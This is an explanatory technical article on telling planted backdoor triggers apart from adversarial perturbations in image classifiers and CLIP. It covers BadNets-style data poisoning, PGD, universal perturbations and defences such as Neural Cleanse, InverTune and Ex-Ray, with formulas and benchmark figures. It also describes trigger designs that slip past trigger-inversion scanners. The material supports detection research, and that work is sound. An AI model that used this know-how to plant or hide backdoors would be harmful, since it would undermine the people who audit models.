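# Telling backdoor triggers from adversarial perturbations in poisoned neural networks

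## What separates a backdoor trigger from an adversarial perturbation?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a neural network during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An adversarial perturbation is also a change to the input, usually a very small one, that makes a network err, but it exploits a weakness that nobody planted. An attacker finds the perturbation by optimisation.

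The difference matters when people inspect a network that somebody else trained. Trigger inversion, a common method, searches for the attacker's trigger by optimising a change to the input until the network gives a suspected target label. The resulting pattern may be the trigger, but it may also be an adversarial perturbation. In that case, the inspector has learned nothing about a backdoor and may well reject a sound network.

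### Poisoning a classifier

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The network's weights, often millions of numbers, determine this function, and training adjusts them until the predictions on a set of labelled images come close to the labels. Training doesn't check whether the labels are true, so anyone who can tamper with the training images and their labels can change the function the network learns.

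*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) did this to a network that classifies US traffic signs. The dataset had 8,612 images, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied some training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained the network on both the originals and the altered copies. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, against 90.0% for a clean network of the same design, so a buyer who tested it on clean photographs would have noticed little. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. A picture of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better than the square (94.2% and 93.7%). The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it,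 and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The 90.3% is an attack success rate, the share of inputs that the network sends to the target label once the pattern is on them. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the suspect network gives to image $x$, $\delta$ for the pattern, $c$ for the target label and $T$ for a set of test images. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(c)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x+\delta)=c\right]$$

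which is in essence the formula in *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a backdoor detector for networks that match images with text. The test images should not belong to class $c$ to begin with, or they count as successes for free.

An attacker can use more or less anything the network is able to learn as a trigger, not just a patch. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, built 19,264 networks in successive rounds to test detectors, roughly half of them with backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists triggers including coloured polygons, polygons that work only on one class of image or only at one spot or only in red, and filters that give the whole picture a sepia tone.

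### Perturbations that nobody planted

Networks that haven't been poisoned also fail on altered inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They then used a crude single-step attack, which shifted the pixels of the test images by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, each in the direction that raised the network's error. Accuracy fell to 6.4%.

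An untargeted attack succeeds when the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define the untargeted problem as finding the smallest $\delta$ for which $f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$. The targeted version requires $f(x+\delta)=c$, where $c$ is the chosen label. Backdoors can also be either kind, but they are usually targeted, and trigger inversion looks for targeted ones.

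The size of the perturbation must be limited, because otherwise the attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign. One common limit caps the number of pixels the attacker may change, in the extreme case at one. The other lets every pixel change but caps how much each can change. Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels, out of a range of 255, on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset.

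The standard way to find a perturbation within such a cap is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from a random point close to the image, the attacker computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a fixed step in the direction that makes the loss larger, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the cap, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

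Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the weights, $y$ is the true label and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed set. On CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 during training and 20 steps for their harder test. A targeted attack uses the same procedure to reduce the loss for the target label. The procedure requires the network's weights, which a defender with a copy of the network also has.

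A perturbation that PGD computes for one image is not much like a trigger, because the attacker has to compute a new one for the next image. A universal perturbation removes that difference. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for finding one fixed pattern that changes the label of most images. The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool an image, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that would give that image another label, then trims the pattern back to the size limit. With 10,000 images to learn from and a cap of 10 levels per pixel, the patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 unseen photographs, depending on which of six well-known networks was attacked. For one of the six, a pattern learned from 500 images fooled the network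 on more than 30% of the unseen photographs.

They had not aimed for a specific wrong label, but when they examined one of the networks closely, it had assigned most of the images to a handful of "dominant labels". So a single, nearly invisible pattern can make a network without a backdoor assign a large share of its inputs to the same few labels, which is close to what a backdoor does.

### A difference of cause

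A backdoor trigger exploits a weakness that somebody put into the network during training, whereas an adversarial perturbation exploits one that would have been there anyway. Jin and colleagues describe the adversarial attacker as passive towards the network, changing only the input, while a backdoor attacker changes the weights as well. The US standards agency NIST likewise lists evasion (attacks on a finished network) and poisoning as separate classes.

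In one BadNets experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network to give a random wrong label whenever the yellow square appeared, and they also tested the square on a clean network. The square reduced the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, a modest loss that one might expect from putting a sticker on a sign. It reduced the poisoned network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%. Because the sticker was the same in both cases, almost all of the second drop came from the poisoned training images.

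*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) calls a universal perturbation a "ghost" backdoor, one that exists even in a clean network. The paper points out that an attacker can pick an arbitrary trigger before the network exists, whereas a universal perturbation depends on the network and has to be computed.

A network trained without poisoning is also susceptible to adversarial perturbations, but not necessarily to the same ones. Noise optimised against the suspect network may fail on a clean network for the same task, because the clean network has slightly different weak points. The same search on the clean network will probably find another pattern that has the same effect.

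None of this is visible from the suspect network's outputs alone. Suppose a defender finds a pattern that sends 95 out of 100 test images to "speed limit". The attack success rate is calculated from the network, the pattern and the test images, without considering how the network came to be the way it is, so a trigger and a targeted universal perturbation can score the same. Reese and colleagues, after years of running detection contests, write that "behaviorally, the two are very similar".

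Size doesn't separate the two either. *CLIP-Inspector* searches for triggers within a cap of 4 levels out of 255, half of what Mądry and colleagues allowed their adversarial perturbations on CIFAR10. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) makes the overlap precise. If a network keeps its label under every change to an image up to some size, then no trigger smaller than that can work on the image. A small trigger that does work is therefore a small change that alters the network's label, which meets the definition of an adversarial perturbation in every respect except cause.

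One observable difference, according to Gao and colleagues, is that a trigger usually has a much higher success rate than a universal perturbation, especially in targeted attacks. This tendency is useful for deciding where to look first, but relying on it for a verdict would be risky. Gu and colleagues' yellow square reached 90.3% in a targeted attack, and the best universal perturbation above reached 93.7% in an untargeted one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second counts any changed label, but they hardly suggest a clear gap.

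The TrojAI test team tried to make backdoor triggers easier to distinguish from adversarial perturbations by building networks that were as resistant to adversarial examples as reasonably possible. False positives remained a major problem throughout the programme, and the competing teams had to write filters to remove them. Many turned out to be ordinary misclassifications by poorly trained networks.

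### What a search can return

A candidate pattern with a high success rate can be any of four things.

| Candidate pattern | Why it works on the suspect network | Evidence of a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | The attacker trained the network to respond to it | Yes |
| Alternative trigger | It differs from the planted trigger but activates the same backdoor | Yes |
| Natural trigger | It consists of real features of the target class | No |
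| Adversarial noise | It exploits a weakness that ordinary training leaves behind | No |

Natural triggers come from shortcuts that a network learns from clean data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Such a network might label a patch of grass "cow". No attacker created this shortcut, but one could still exploit it.

A defender can't reliably tell a backdoor trigger from an adversarial perturbation by looking at the recovered pattern. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that even when a search has found the right target label, the pattern it recovers often looks little like the original trigger. It also warns that an imprecise search may recover features of the original image instead. A blotchy, meaningless candidate is therefore weak evidence either way, since it could be noise or a poor reconstruction of a real trigger.

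### What the defender has to work with

The typical defender has bought or downloaded a finished network, or paid someone else to train it. They can run the network, usually read its weights, and test it on a few suitable clean images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 11,492 pairings of attack and defence in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark. Most of its defences for finished networks fit this situation, taking the network and a set of clean images as input. The defender does not have the training data, where the doctored copies would be easier to find, and does not know the trigger, the target label or whether there is a backdoor at all.

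The defender also lacks the network that an honest trainer would have produced, and so cannot make the comparison that Gu and colleagues use to define a backdoor. Under their definition, the poisoned network's predictions differ from the honestly trained network's on inputs with the trigger. Checking accuracy on clean images does not solve this problem, because the attacker designs the network to pass that check.

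A defender who mistakes an adversarial perturbation for a trigger will either discard a sound network that may have been expensive to train or try to repair it, and Reese and colleagues note that repair always reduces accuracy on clean images to some extent. A defender who makes the opposite mistake will deploy a network that contains a backdoor.

A defence can also fail by correctly detecting that a network is poisoned but identifying the wrong pattern. *GARD* (2026) describes a case with InverTune, a repair method that first uses an optimised adversarial patch to estimate the attacker's target label. The poisoned network had the target label "banana" and a trigger spread over the whole image, with a success rate of 93.77%. InverTune's patch made the network classify 72.95% of the test images as "screen", so the repair targeted the wrong label. Afterwards, the real trigger still succeeded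 about 73% of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct label, InverTune reduced this to 3.45%, with no difference in accuracy on clean images.

That is one constructed case from a paper that proposes a rival defence, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. It does fit with an observation in *Isolate Trigger* that, once the defender knows the target label, retraining the network to ignore a supposed trigger can push the success rate below 30% even if the supposed trigger is a randomly generated image. A poor likeness of the trigger may be enough to repair the network, but a perturbation that points to the wrong label can leave the backdoor almost intact.

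## Why does a search for the trigger drift into adversarial perturbations?

Trigger inversion can return either the planted trigger or an adversarial perturbation. The result depends on how the defender measures a pattern's size, the shape of the trigger, and how steeply the network's output changes around the trigger.

### How Neural Cleanse searches

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is the usual starting point, and most later methods modify it. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean network, a change that gets every dog and every bird labelled "cat" must be large. If an attacker has trained the network to answer "cat" whenever a small white square appears, adding the square is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the attacker's label therefore can't be larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change needed for any other label.

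The defender takes one label $c$ and optimises two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the original. The stamped image is

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where $m$ is 1 the pattern replaces the image, where it is 0 the image stays as it was, and a value of 0.2 leaves a faint tint. A sticker on a stop sign needs only zeros and ones, but the values in between allow gradient descent to adjust the mask in small steps. The search then solves

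$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}L(\theta,x',c)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

where $X$ is the defender's set of clean images. The first term is small when the network gives label $c$ to the stamped images. The second is the total of the mask, so it penalises patterns that cover a lot of the picture. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern still changes the label of more than 99% of the images.

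The defender repeats this for every label, which takes a while: 5.2 hours for a face recogniser with 1,283 labels. The result is one candidate pattern per label, and the decision depends on comparing their sizes. Write $s_c$ for the mask total of label $c$. The test takes the median of all the sizes, then the median distance from that median (the MAD), and computes

$$\text{anomaly index}(c)=\frac{|s_c-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

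The factor 1.4826 puts the index in units of standard deviations if the mask sizes are normally distributed. A label counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose the median mask covers 166 pixels and the MAD is 10. A label whose mask covers only 8 pixels then has an index of 158/14.8, or about 10.7.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six poisoned networks and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every poisoned network and below 2 for every clean one. On traffic signs, the recovered mask was in the right place and had a total of 14.71, against 16 for the planted square. The match was much worse for two face recognisers whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The search returned masks totalling 311 and 574, compared with 3,481 and 3,598 for the planted triggers, and they were elsewhere in the image.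 These smaller patterns excited the same neurons as the planted ones, so they were alternative triggers, and a defender who found them would have been right to reject the network.

### No term for the cause

The first term of the objective rewards a pattern for producing label $c$, and the second rewards it for being small. A compact universal perturbation towards $c$ would do well on both. Neither term refers to training, so any evidence that somebody planted the pattern has to come from the outlier test. That test assumes that planted shortcuts are much smaller than those left by ordinary training, and that the ordinary ones are of similar size for all labels.

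Wang and colleagues don't seem to have considered adversarial perturbations much of a threat to Neural Cleanse. They define an adversarial attack as a change made for one image that is ineffective on others, so by their definition a pattern that works on 99% of images could hardly be adversarial. This definition is too narrow, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published universal perturbations, which work across many images, three years earlier. Those patterns covered the whole picture and fell short of 99%, so Neural Cleanse would not have returned them as they stood. But they also favoured a few dominant labels, and an outlier test on label sizes is sensitive to that kind of unevenness.

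In the poisoned face recogniser with 1,283 labels, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 clean labels as well as the infected one, and in another network it flagged one clean label. Some of these false alarms could be due to chance, because about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution fall more than two standard deviations below the centre, which would be 29 of the 1,283 labels. But chance can't explain all of them, because the clean version of the face recogniser had no label past the threshold.

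Wang and colleagues reply that the flagged labels are easier to attack than the rest, and that repairing them as well lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That is a fair answer for someone who intends to repair the network anyway, but it is less helpful to a buyer who has to decide whether the supplier tampered with it.

*TABOR* (2019), which proposes a competing method, reports false alarms from Neural Cleanse on traffic signs and three wrongly flagged labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It describes the search as moving through an "adversarial subspace", a region of input changes that contains many working patterns besides the trigger. How many there are varies with the shape, size and position of the trigger, and *TABOR* blames this for the instability of Neural Cleanse. (Some false alarms have a different source, namely real features of the target class.)

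### A linear example

A network simple enough to calculate by hand shows how the size limit steers the search. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Let the score for the target label, measured against its closest rival, be a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3072}w_i x_i+b$$

Suppose the weights in a clean network have an average absolute value of 0.01. An attacker who may change each input by 8/255 moves every one in the direction that raises the score, and the score rises by

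$$3072\times 0.01\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 0.96$$

Each change is barely visible, but there are 3,072 of them. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels has only 27 inputs. Even if each changed by 1, the full range from black to white, the patch would raise the score by only 27 × 0.01 = 0.27. So in the clean network, faint noise over the whole image raises the score more than three times as much as a solid patch.

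Now suppose poisoning has raised the weights under the patch to 0.2. The same patch then moves the score by 27 × 0.2 = 5.4. What a search finds depends on the limit the defender sets.

| Limit on the change | Largest shift, clean network | Largest shift, poisoned network | Part of the poisoned shift due to the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input, by at most 8/255 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 15% |
| At most 27 inputs, each by up to 1 | 0.27 | 5.4 | 100% |

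When the search limits how much each input can change, the best perturbation is noise over the whole image, even in the poisoned network. That noise includes the trigger, but the trigger accounts for 15% of the effect, and the total effect is only 17% larger than it would be in a clean network. A defender could easily miss that difference. When the search instead limits how many inputs can change, it selects the trigger patch, and the effect is 20 times as large as in a clean network.

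Neural Cleanse uses neither cap and instead penalises the mask total. Suppose the score has to rise by 5 before nearly all images change their label. An ordinary pixel contributes at most 0.03 (three inputs at 0.01), so an uninfected label needs a mask of about 167 pixels. In the poisoned network, a pixel under the patch contributes 0.6, so a little over 8 of them are enough. The outlier test would easily detect this difference.

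But a mask total of 167 can be 167 fully covered pixels or a mask of 0.16 on each of the image's 1,024 pixels. If the weights are equal, both have the same effect and the same penalty. The penalty therefore does not exclude noise. It favours the planted patch only because the patch has larger weights than its surroundings. For a label without a backdoor, the search will still return something.

The advantage disappears if the trigger is large. If the same 5.4 is spread over a square of 14 by 14 pixels, each pixel contributes about 0.028, slightly less than an ordinary pixel. Wang and colleagues saw this on traffic-sign images of the same 32 by 32 size. They enlarged the white square, and once it was bigger than 14 by 14, the recovered mask was about as large as those of the clean labels and the index fell below the threshold. The close match between their result and this calculation is luck.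 In their face recogniser, where changing an image to a clean label takes a much larger mask, the method still worked with triggers covering 39% of the image.

*GARD* reports a measurement consistent with the table, made on two poisoned versions of CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with text. Both backdoors have the target "mushroom", but they come from different attacks. The BadCLIP trigger is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in a corner, and the BadVision trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. For each of 256 photographs, the researchers computed a change to all pixels, capped in size, and, separately, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the centre. They optimised each to move the network's internal representation as far as possible from the original, with no target label.

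On the network with the spread-out trigger, the change to all pixels raised the probability of "mushroom" by 30.61 percentage points over a random starting pattern, and the central patch raised it by 0.03. On the network with the corner-patch trigger, the central patch raised it by 3.43 points and the change to all pixels by 0.11. No other class out of 1,000 rose by more than those 3.43 points. When the kind of change didn't match the kind of trigger, "mushroom" ranked 218th on one network and 147th on the other.

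The central patch was in the wrong place and had four times the area of the planted one, so the search evidently doesn't need the trigger's exact shape, but it does need roughly the right kind of size limit. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they have to guess which kind to use.

### Why gradients find some triggers and miss others

A suitable limit makes the trigger a good solution, but the search still has to reach it. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position. If the region of patterns that activate the backdoor is narrow and steep-sided, most starting points are too far away for the slope there to lead toward it, and a search that comes close may step over it.

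Zhu, Tang and colleagues measure this in *Gradient Shaping* (2024) by taking an image with the trigger on it and looking for the smallest change within the trigger area that makes the network give a different label. They call the average over many images the trigger effective radius. A large radius means the output changes slowly around the trigger, so a rough copy will also work.

They measured the radius for ten kinds of backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 and tested how well Neural Cleanse separated poisoned networks from clean ones, using ten poisoned and ten clean networks per attack. Attacks with a larger radius were easier to detect. The radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in detection scores ($r^2=0.60$), although ten attacks is a small sample.

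Zhu and colleagues also show theoretically that, for a one-variable function made up of straight segments, a gradient search from a random start is more likely to end at the best solution when the basin around that solution is wide. A real network has thousands of inputs and a much more irregular surface, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it for practical cases.

Common triggers tend to have wide basins because they are simple. A network can learn a coloured square more easily than what a truck looks like, and Zhu and colleagues found that backdoors often tolerate more noise in the trigger than the main task tolerates in its features. This helps to explain why inversion methods have done well in competitions, winning nine of eleven TrojAI rounds by Zhu and colleagues' count.

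The output often changes slowly around a backdoor trigger, but it doesn't have to. Zhu and colleagues built working backdoors around which the output changed quickly. In one test, Neural Cleanse scored about 55% at detecting them, where guessing scores 50%, even though its search took very small steps. A search that finds no trigger is therefore weak evidence that a network is clean.

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes a loss landscape with two low regions for the target label, a large one where the label's ordinary images lie and a small, isolated one that the backdoor created. From a typical clean image, the gradient points to the large region, so the search misses the trigger and produces a pattern that resembles the target class or covers too much of the image.

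In their tests, Neural Cleanse's accuracy depended heavily on the type of trigger. Each test used 20 poisoned and 20 clean networks, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Type of trigger | Accuracy of Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|
| Patch that works on all images | 0.88 |
| Patch that works on one class only | 0.53 |
| "Nashville" photo filter | 0.55 |
| "Toaster" photo filter | 0.45 |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 0.65 |

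For one network with a warping trigger, the recovered mask was so large that it looked like one for a clean label, and this drift led Neural Cleanse to miss the backdoor. In Wang and colleagues' face recogniser, the problem was false alarms instead.

Cheng and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, which reached at least 0.88 in each of these tests after learning from examples of each attack. But Reese and colleagues, from the TrojAI test team, support their general point. They report that inversion achieved acceptable results in more than half of the rounds, but that it needs careful tuning and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label or when a trigger resembles harmless patterns in the data. Cheng and colleagues add that in the rounds completed when they wrote, the organisers had told the teams beforehand which types of trigger and what range of sizes to expect. Someone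 who downloads a network has no such information, so the competition results probably overstate how well inversion works in practice.

### A search that pointed to the wrong label

Neural Cleanse can try every label because an ordinary classifier has a fixed list of them. CLIP has no such list, since it can compare an image with any text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, therefore guess the target first and reconstruct the trigger afterwards. They compute a universal adversarial perturbation, apply it to clean images and pick the label whose share of the predictions rises the most:

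$$\hat c=\arg\max_y\left(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\right)$$

InverTune deliberately uses this drift. Sun and colleagues argue that a search for adversarial perturbations in a poisoned network tends to find the weakness the backdoor created, so the perturbed images end up with the attacker's label. In their example, the share of "mushroom", the true target, rose by 97.23%, and the next label, "agaric" (another mushroom), rose by 2.13%. InverTune then searches for a mask and a pattern, much as Neural Cleanse does, with extra terms for CLIP's combination of images and text.

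The InverTune failure described earlier, where it chose "screen" instead of the true target "banana", comes from a controlled comparison in *GARD*. *GARD* compares two versions of a CLIP model with a BadCLIP backdoor. The first has a small optimised patch as its trigger. The second replaces the patch with an adversarial pattern over the whole image and keeps the target and all other settings the same. In these tests, InverTune's perturbation was a patch covering only part of the image.

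With the original trigger, InverTune's patch caused the network to label 76.34% of the test images "banana", the backdoor's actual target. With the new trigger, the response for "banana" was negligible, and the network gave 72.95% of the images the same wrong label. A defender who saw only this second result would have had no reason to doubt that the wrong label was the target.

Supplying the label "banana" by hand cut the trigger's success rate to 3.45%, which is 69.17 points lower than with "screen". Only the label differed between the two repairs, so this is good evidence that the wrong label caused the failure in this case.

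The linear example explains only part of this. In a linear network, a trigger spread over the whole image would raise many weights a little. A small patch would pick up little of that effect, but it would still favour "banana" slightly over an unpoisoned label. CLIP showed no such preference. The network is far from linear over changes as large as a solid patch, and other weaknesses evidently had a larger effect at that scale.

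*GARD* reports a second failure on the network poisoned with BadVision. The true target was "mushroom", but InverTune chose "maraca", whose share of the predictions rose from 0.126% to 8.680%. "Mushroom" reached only 1.012%, in seventh place. An 8.680% share is a much weaker signal than 72.95%, and a cautious defender might have stopped there. After the repair, the trigger still worked on 55.70% of images. *GARD* does not report a run with the correct label for this network, so it is less certain how much of that is due to the wrong label.

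They attribute both failures to the mismatch between a local patch and a trigger that covers the whole image. That can't fully explain them, because InverTune worked fairly well against two other whole-image triggers in their own main tests. On the same type of CLIP model, it reduced the success rate to 1.98% for a trigger that blends a second picture into the image and to 9.91% for one that adds a regular wave pattern. The two triggers it failed against were both produced by optimisation, as adversarial perturbations are. That may be the more important difference, but two cases are too few to establish it.

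## Which patterns fool networks that nobody poisoned?

Defenders who search clean networks often find patterns that they could mistake for backdoor triggers. Some of these patterns look like noise and others contain recognisable features of the target class, but the two kinds overlap. The number of patterns found depends on the search method, the limit on pattern size and the number of clean images available.

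### Noise over the whole image

The universal perturbations described earlier all came from clean networks, and a single network has many of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm five times on the GoogLeNet network, shuffling the images each time, and obtained five different patterns. On a scale where identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones 0, no two scored above 0.1.

They also tried to remove the weakness by training the network most vulnerable to the attack for five more passes through the data, with universal perturbations added to about half of the images. A newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7% before the extra training.

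Those patterns were untargeted. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) produced targeted ones by training a second network to generate a universal pattern for a chosen label. Although the pattern changed each pixel of an ImageNet photograph by at most 10 levels out of 255, it made the attacked network give a large share of the photographs the chosen label. The patterns also contained shapes that resembled the target class. Even an untargeted search, with a different size limit, produced a pattern with something like a bird in one corner.

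In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared a network's output scores for images and for perturbations. They concluded that a universal perturbation contains dominant features, while the photograph beneath it acts like noise. They then made targeted universal perturbations without the network's original training data. If they are right, adversarial noise and natural triggers differ partly in how they look to people, because a pattern that looks meaningless to a person may contain features the network associates with the target class.

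### Small patches in clean networks

A small patch can fool a network that nobody poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found such a patch for VGG16, a widely used ImageNet network that they had downloaded from the official PyTorch website. The patch measured about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, and made the network give the same label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation photographs. The planted patch they show for comparison, from a poisoned ImageNet network, covered 4.6% of the image, so a defender judging by size alone would have found the clean network more suspicious.

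Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, searched for patterns that make a network label images of one class as another. Their ImageNet network was also clean, a normally trained model from the Keras software library. Changing 822 pixels made it label 35 of the 50 loggerhead turtles in the validation set (70%) "kangaroo". Across eight pairs of classes, formed from two source classes and four targets, the patterns changed between 432 and 822 pixels and worked on an average of 62.26% of the images.

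Neural Cleanse did much worse on the turtles. Its pattern changed about 27,000 pixels, more than half of the image, and worked on 28% of the turtles. Tao, Shen and colleagues attribute this to the way the method multiplies the mask by the pattern. Optimising both at once is difficult, and the search tends to leave many mask values between 0 and 0.1 that can't be removed without losing the effect. A penalty on the mask total allows these small values to spread across many pixels.

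Their method uses no mask and instead gives each pixel one variable for brightening and another for darkening. The penalty is almost flat near zero change and near the maximum change, so most pixels end up unchanged and a few change a great deal. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, changing 39 pixels with this method made the network classify 83% of plane images as dogs, while Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels and succeeded with 66%.

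The better search also helps with poisoned networks. In one TrojAI example, it recovered an 86-pixel pattern, compared with 381 pixels for Neural Cleanse. It raised an existing scanner's accuracy by 2% on 300 clean and poisoned TrojAI networks. But it shrinks the patterns from clean networks too, so a defender can't reuse a size threshold that was set with a different search method.

### Pieces of the target class

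In *Ex-Ray*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) searched a clean ImageNet network for a pattern that would make it classify hummingbirds as juncos, which are small songbirds. They found a natural trigger, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels with what looks like a junco's eyes and beak, which worked on 78% of the hummingbird images. They argue that neither the network nor its maker is to blame, since any network that separates two similar birds is likely to have such a pattern.

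Natural triggers don't even require optimisation. In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (2022), a later paper on the same method, the researchers cut pieces out of a dog picture and pasted them onto other CIFAR-10 images. In clean networks, a piece of 80 pixels, about 8% of the image, sent 39% of the images to "dog". A piece of 200 pixels sent 70%. (An attacker could also choose such a piece as the planted trigger.)

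The second round of TrojAI had many natural triggers because of how the organisers made the images. Each image showed a synthetic traffic sign in front of a street scene, and some signs differed only in a small symbol at the centre. One clean network had two classes that were both blue octagons. The scanner ABS examines individual neurons to guess likely target labels, then searches for a patch. On this network, it returned a small pattern that, for signs from one class, resembled the symbol on the other. ABS and Neural Cleanse both reported the network as poisoned.

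Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in that round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. This figure is close to their false-alarm rate for ABS, which flagged 218 of the 552 when it could change up to 900 pixels, so it partly depends on the scanner and its settings. When ABS could change up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400. A stricter limit would avoid many of these errors but miss some real triggers, because the planted polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels.

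For the third round, the organisers trained the networks to resist adversarial examples, and false alarms became less frequent. In the fourth round, they supplied only 2 to 5 clean images instead of 10 to 20, and ABS wrongly flagged 355 of 504 clean networks when it searched for patches. Liu and colleagues point out that with so few images, it is easy to find a pattern that fools the network on all of them. Such a pattern may fail on other images, so testing it on more images would catch some of these errors.

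### How Ex-Ray compares features

Ex-Ray checks whether a candidate pattern changes the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the pattern as natural. It needs a few clean images of each class and a scanner such as ABS to supply the candidates.

The method works on a hidden layer, usually a late one. The output of that layer is a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image some feature appears. Write $\phi(x)$ for these maps and $h$ for the rest of the network, so that $f(x)=h(\phi(x))$. Take an image $x_v$ from the victim class $v$, whose label the pattern changes, and an image $x_c$ from the target class $c$. Ex-Ray looks for a list of numbers $M$, one between 0 and 1 for each feature map, that satisfies both of these conditions:

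$$h\big((1-M)\,\phi(x_v)+M\,\phi(x_c)\big)=c$$

$$h\big((1-M)\,\phi(x_c)+M\,\phi(x_v)\big)=v$$

The two images exchange a feature map if its entry in $M$ is 1, keep their own if it is 0, and mix the two for values in between. The first condition requires that the exchange make the network classify the victim image as the target class, and the second that it make the network classify the target image as the victim class. Exchanging every feature map always satisfies both conditions, so the search starts with every entry at 1 and then reduces the sum of $M$ as far as it can while still satisfying them.

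Ex-Ray needs the second condition because a pattern can cause an error by hiding the features the network uses to recognise the victim class, without adding anything from the target class. Looking only at what turns $v$ into $c$ can miss those features, but the reverse exchange reveals them.

Ex-Ray computes two such lists. $M_1$ compares clean images of the victim class with clean images of the target class. $M_2$ compares the victim images with the same images after stamping them with the candidate pattern. The candidate counts as natural if the lists overlap enough:

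$$\sum_i\min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i})>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

The threshold $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has five feature maps and the two classes differ by $M_1=(1,\,0,\,1,\,0,\,0.5)$. A candidate with $M_2=(1,\,0,\,0.8,\,0,\,0)$ has an overlap of 1.8. The smaller of the two totals is also 1.8, so the overlap is 100%. A candidate with $M_2=(0,\,1,\,0,\,0.8,\,0.2)$ has an overlap of 0.2 out of 2, or 10%, so it works mainly through features that don't normally separate these classes.

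The search for $M$ is imprecise, and with few images the two lists may differ by chance. Ex-Ray therefore also tests each list in the other's place. The candidate also counts as natural if $M_1$ can swap the labels of stamped and unstamped images and $M_2$ can swap the labels of the two classes, each with more than 80% success in both directions. Ex-Ray classifies a network as clean if all of its candidates are natural.

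### What Ex-Ray removes, and at what cost

Liu and colleagues ran ABS with generous size limits, so that it would miss few poisoned networks, and then applied Ex-Ray to its candidates.

| Networks and type of trigger | Poisoned networks caught, before and after Ex-Ray | Clean networks flagged, before and after Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
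| TrojAI round 2, filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 3, filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
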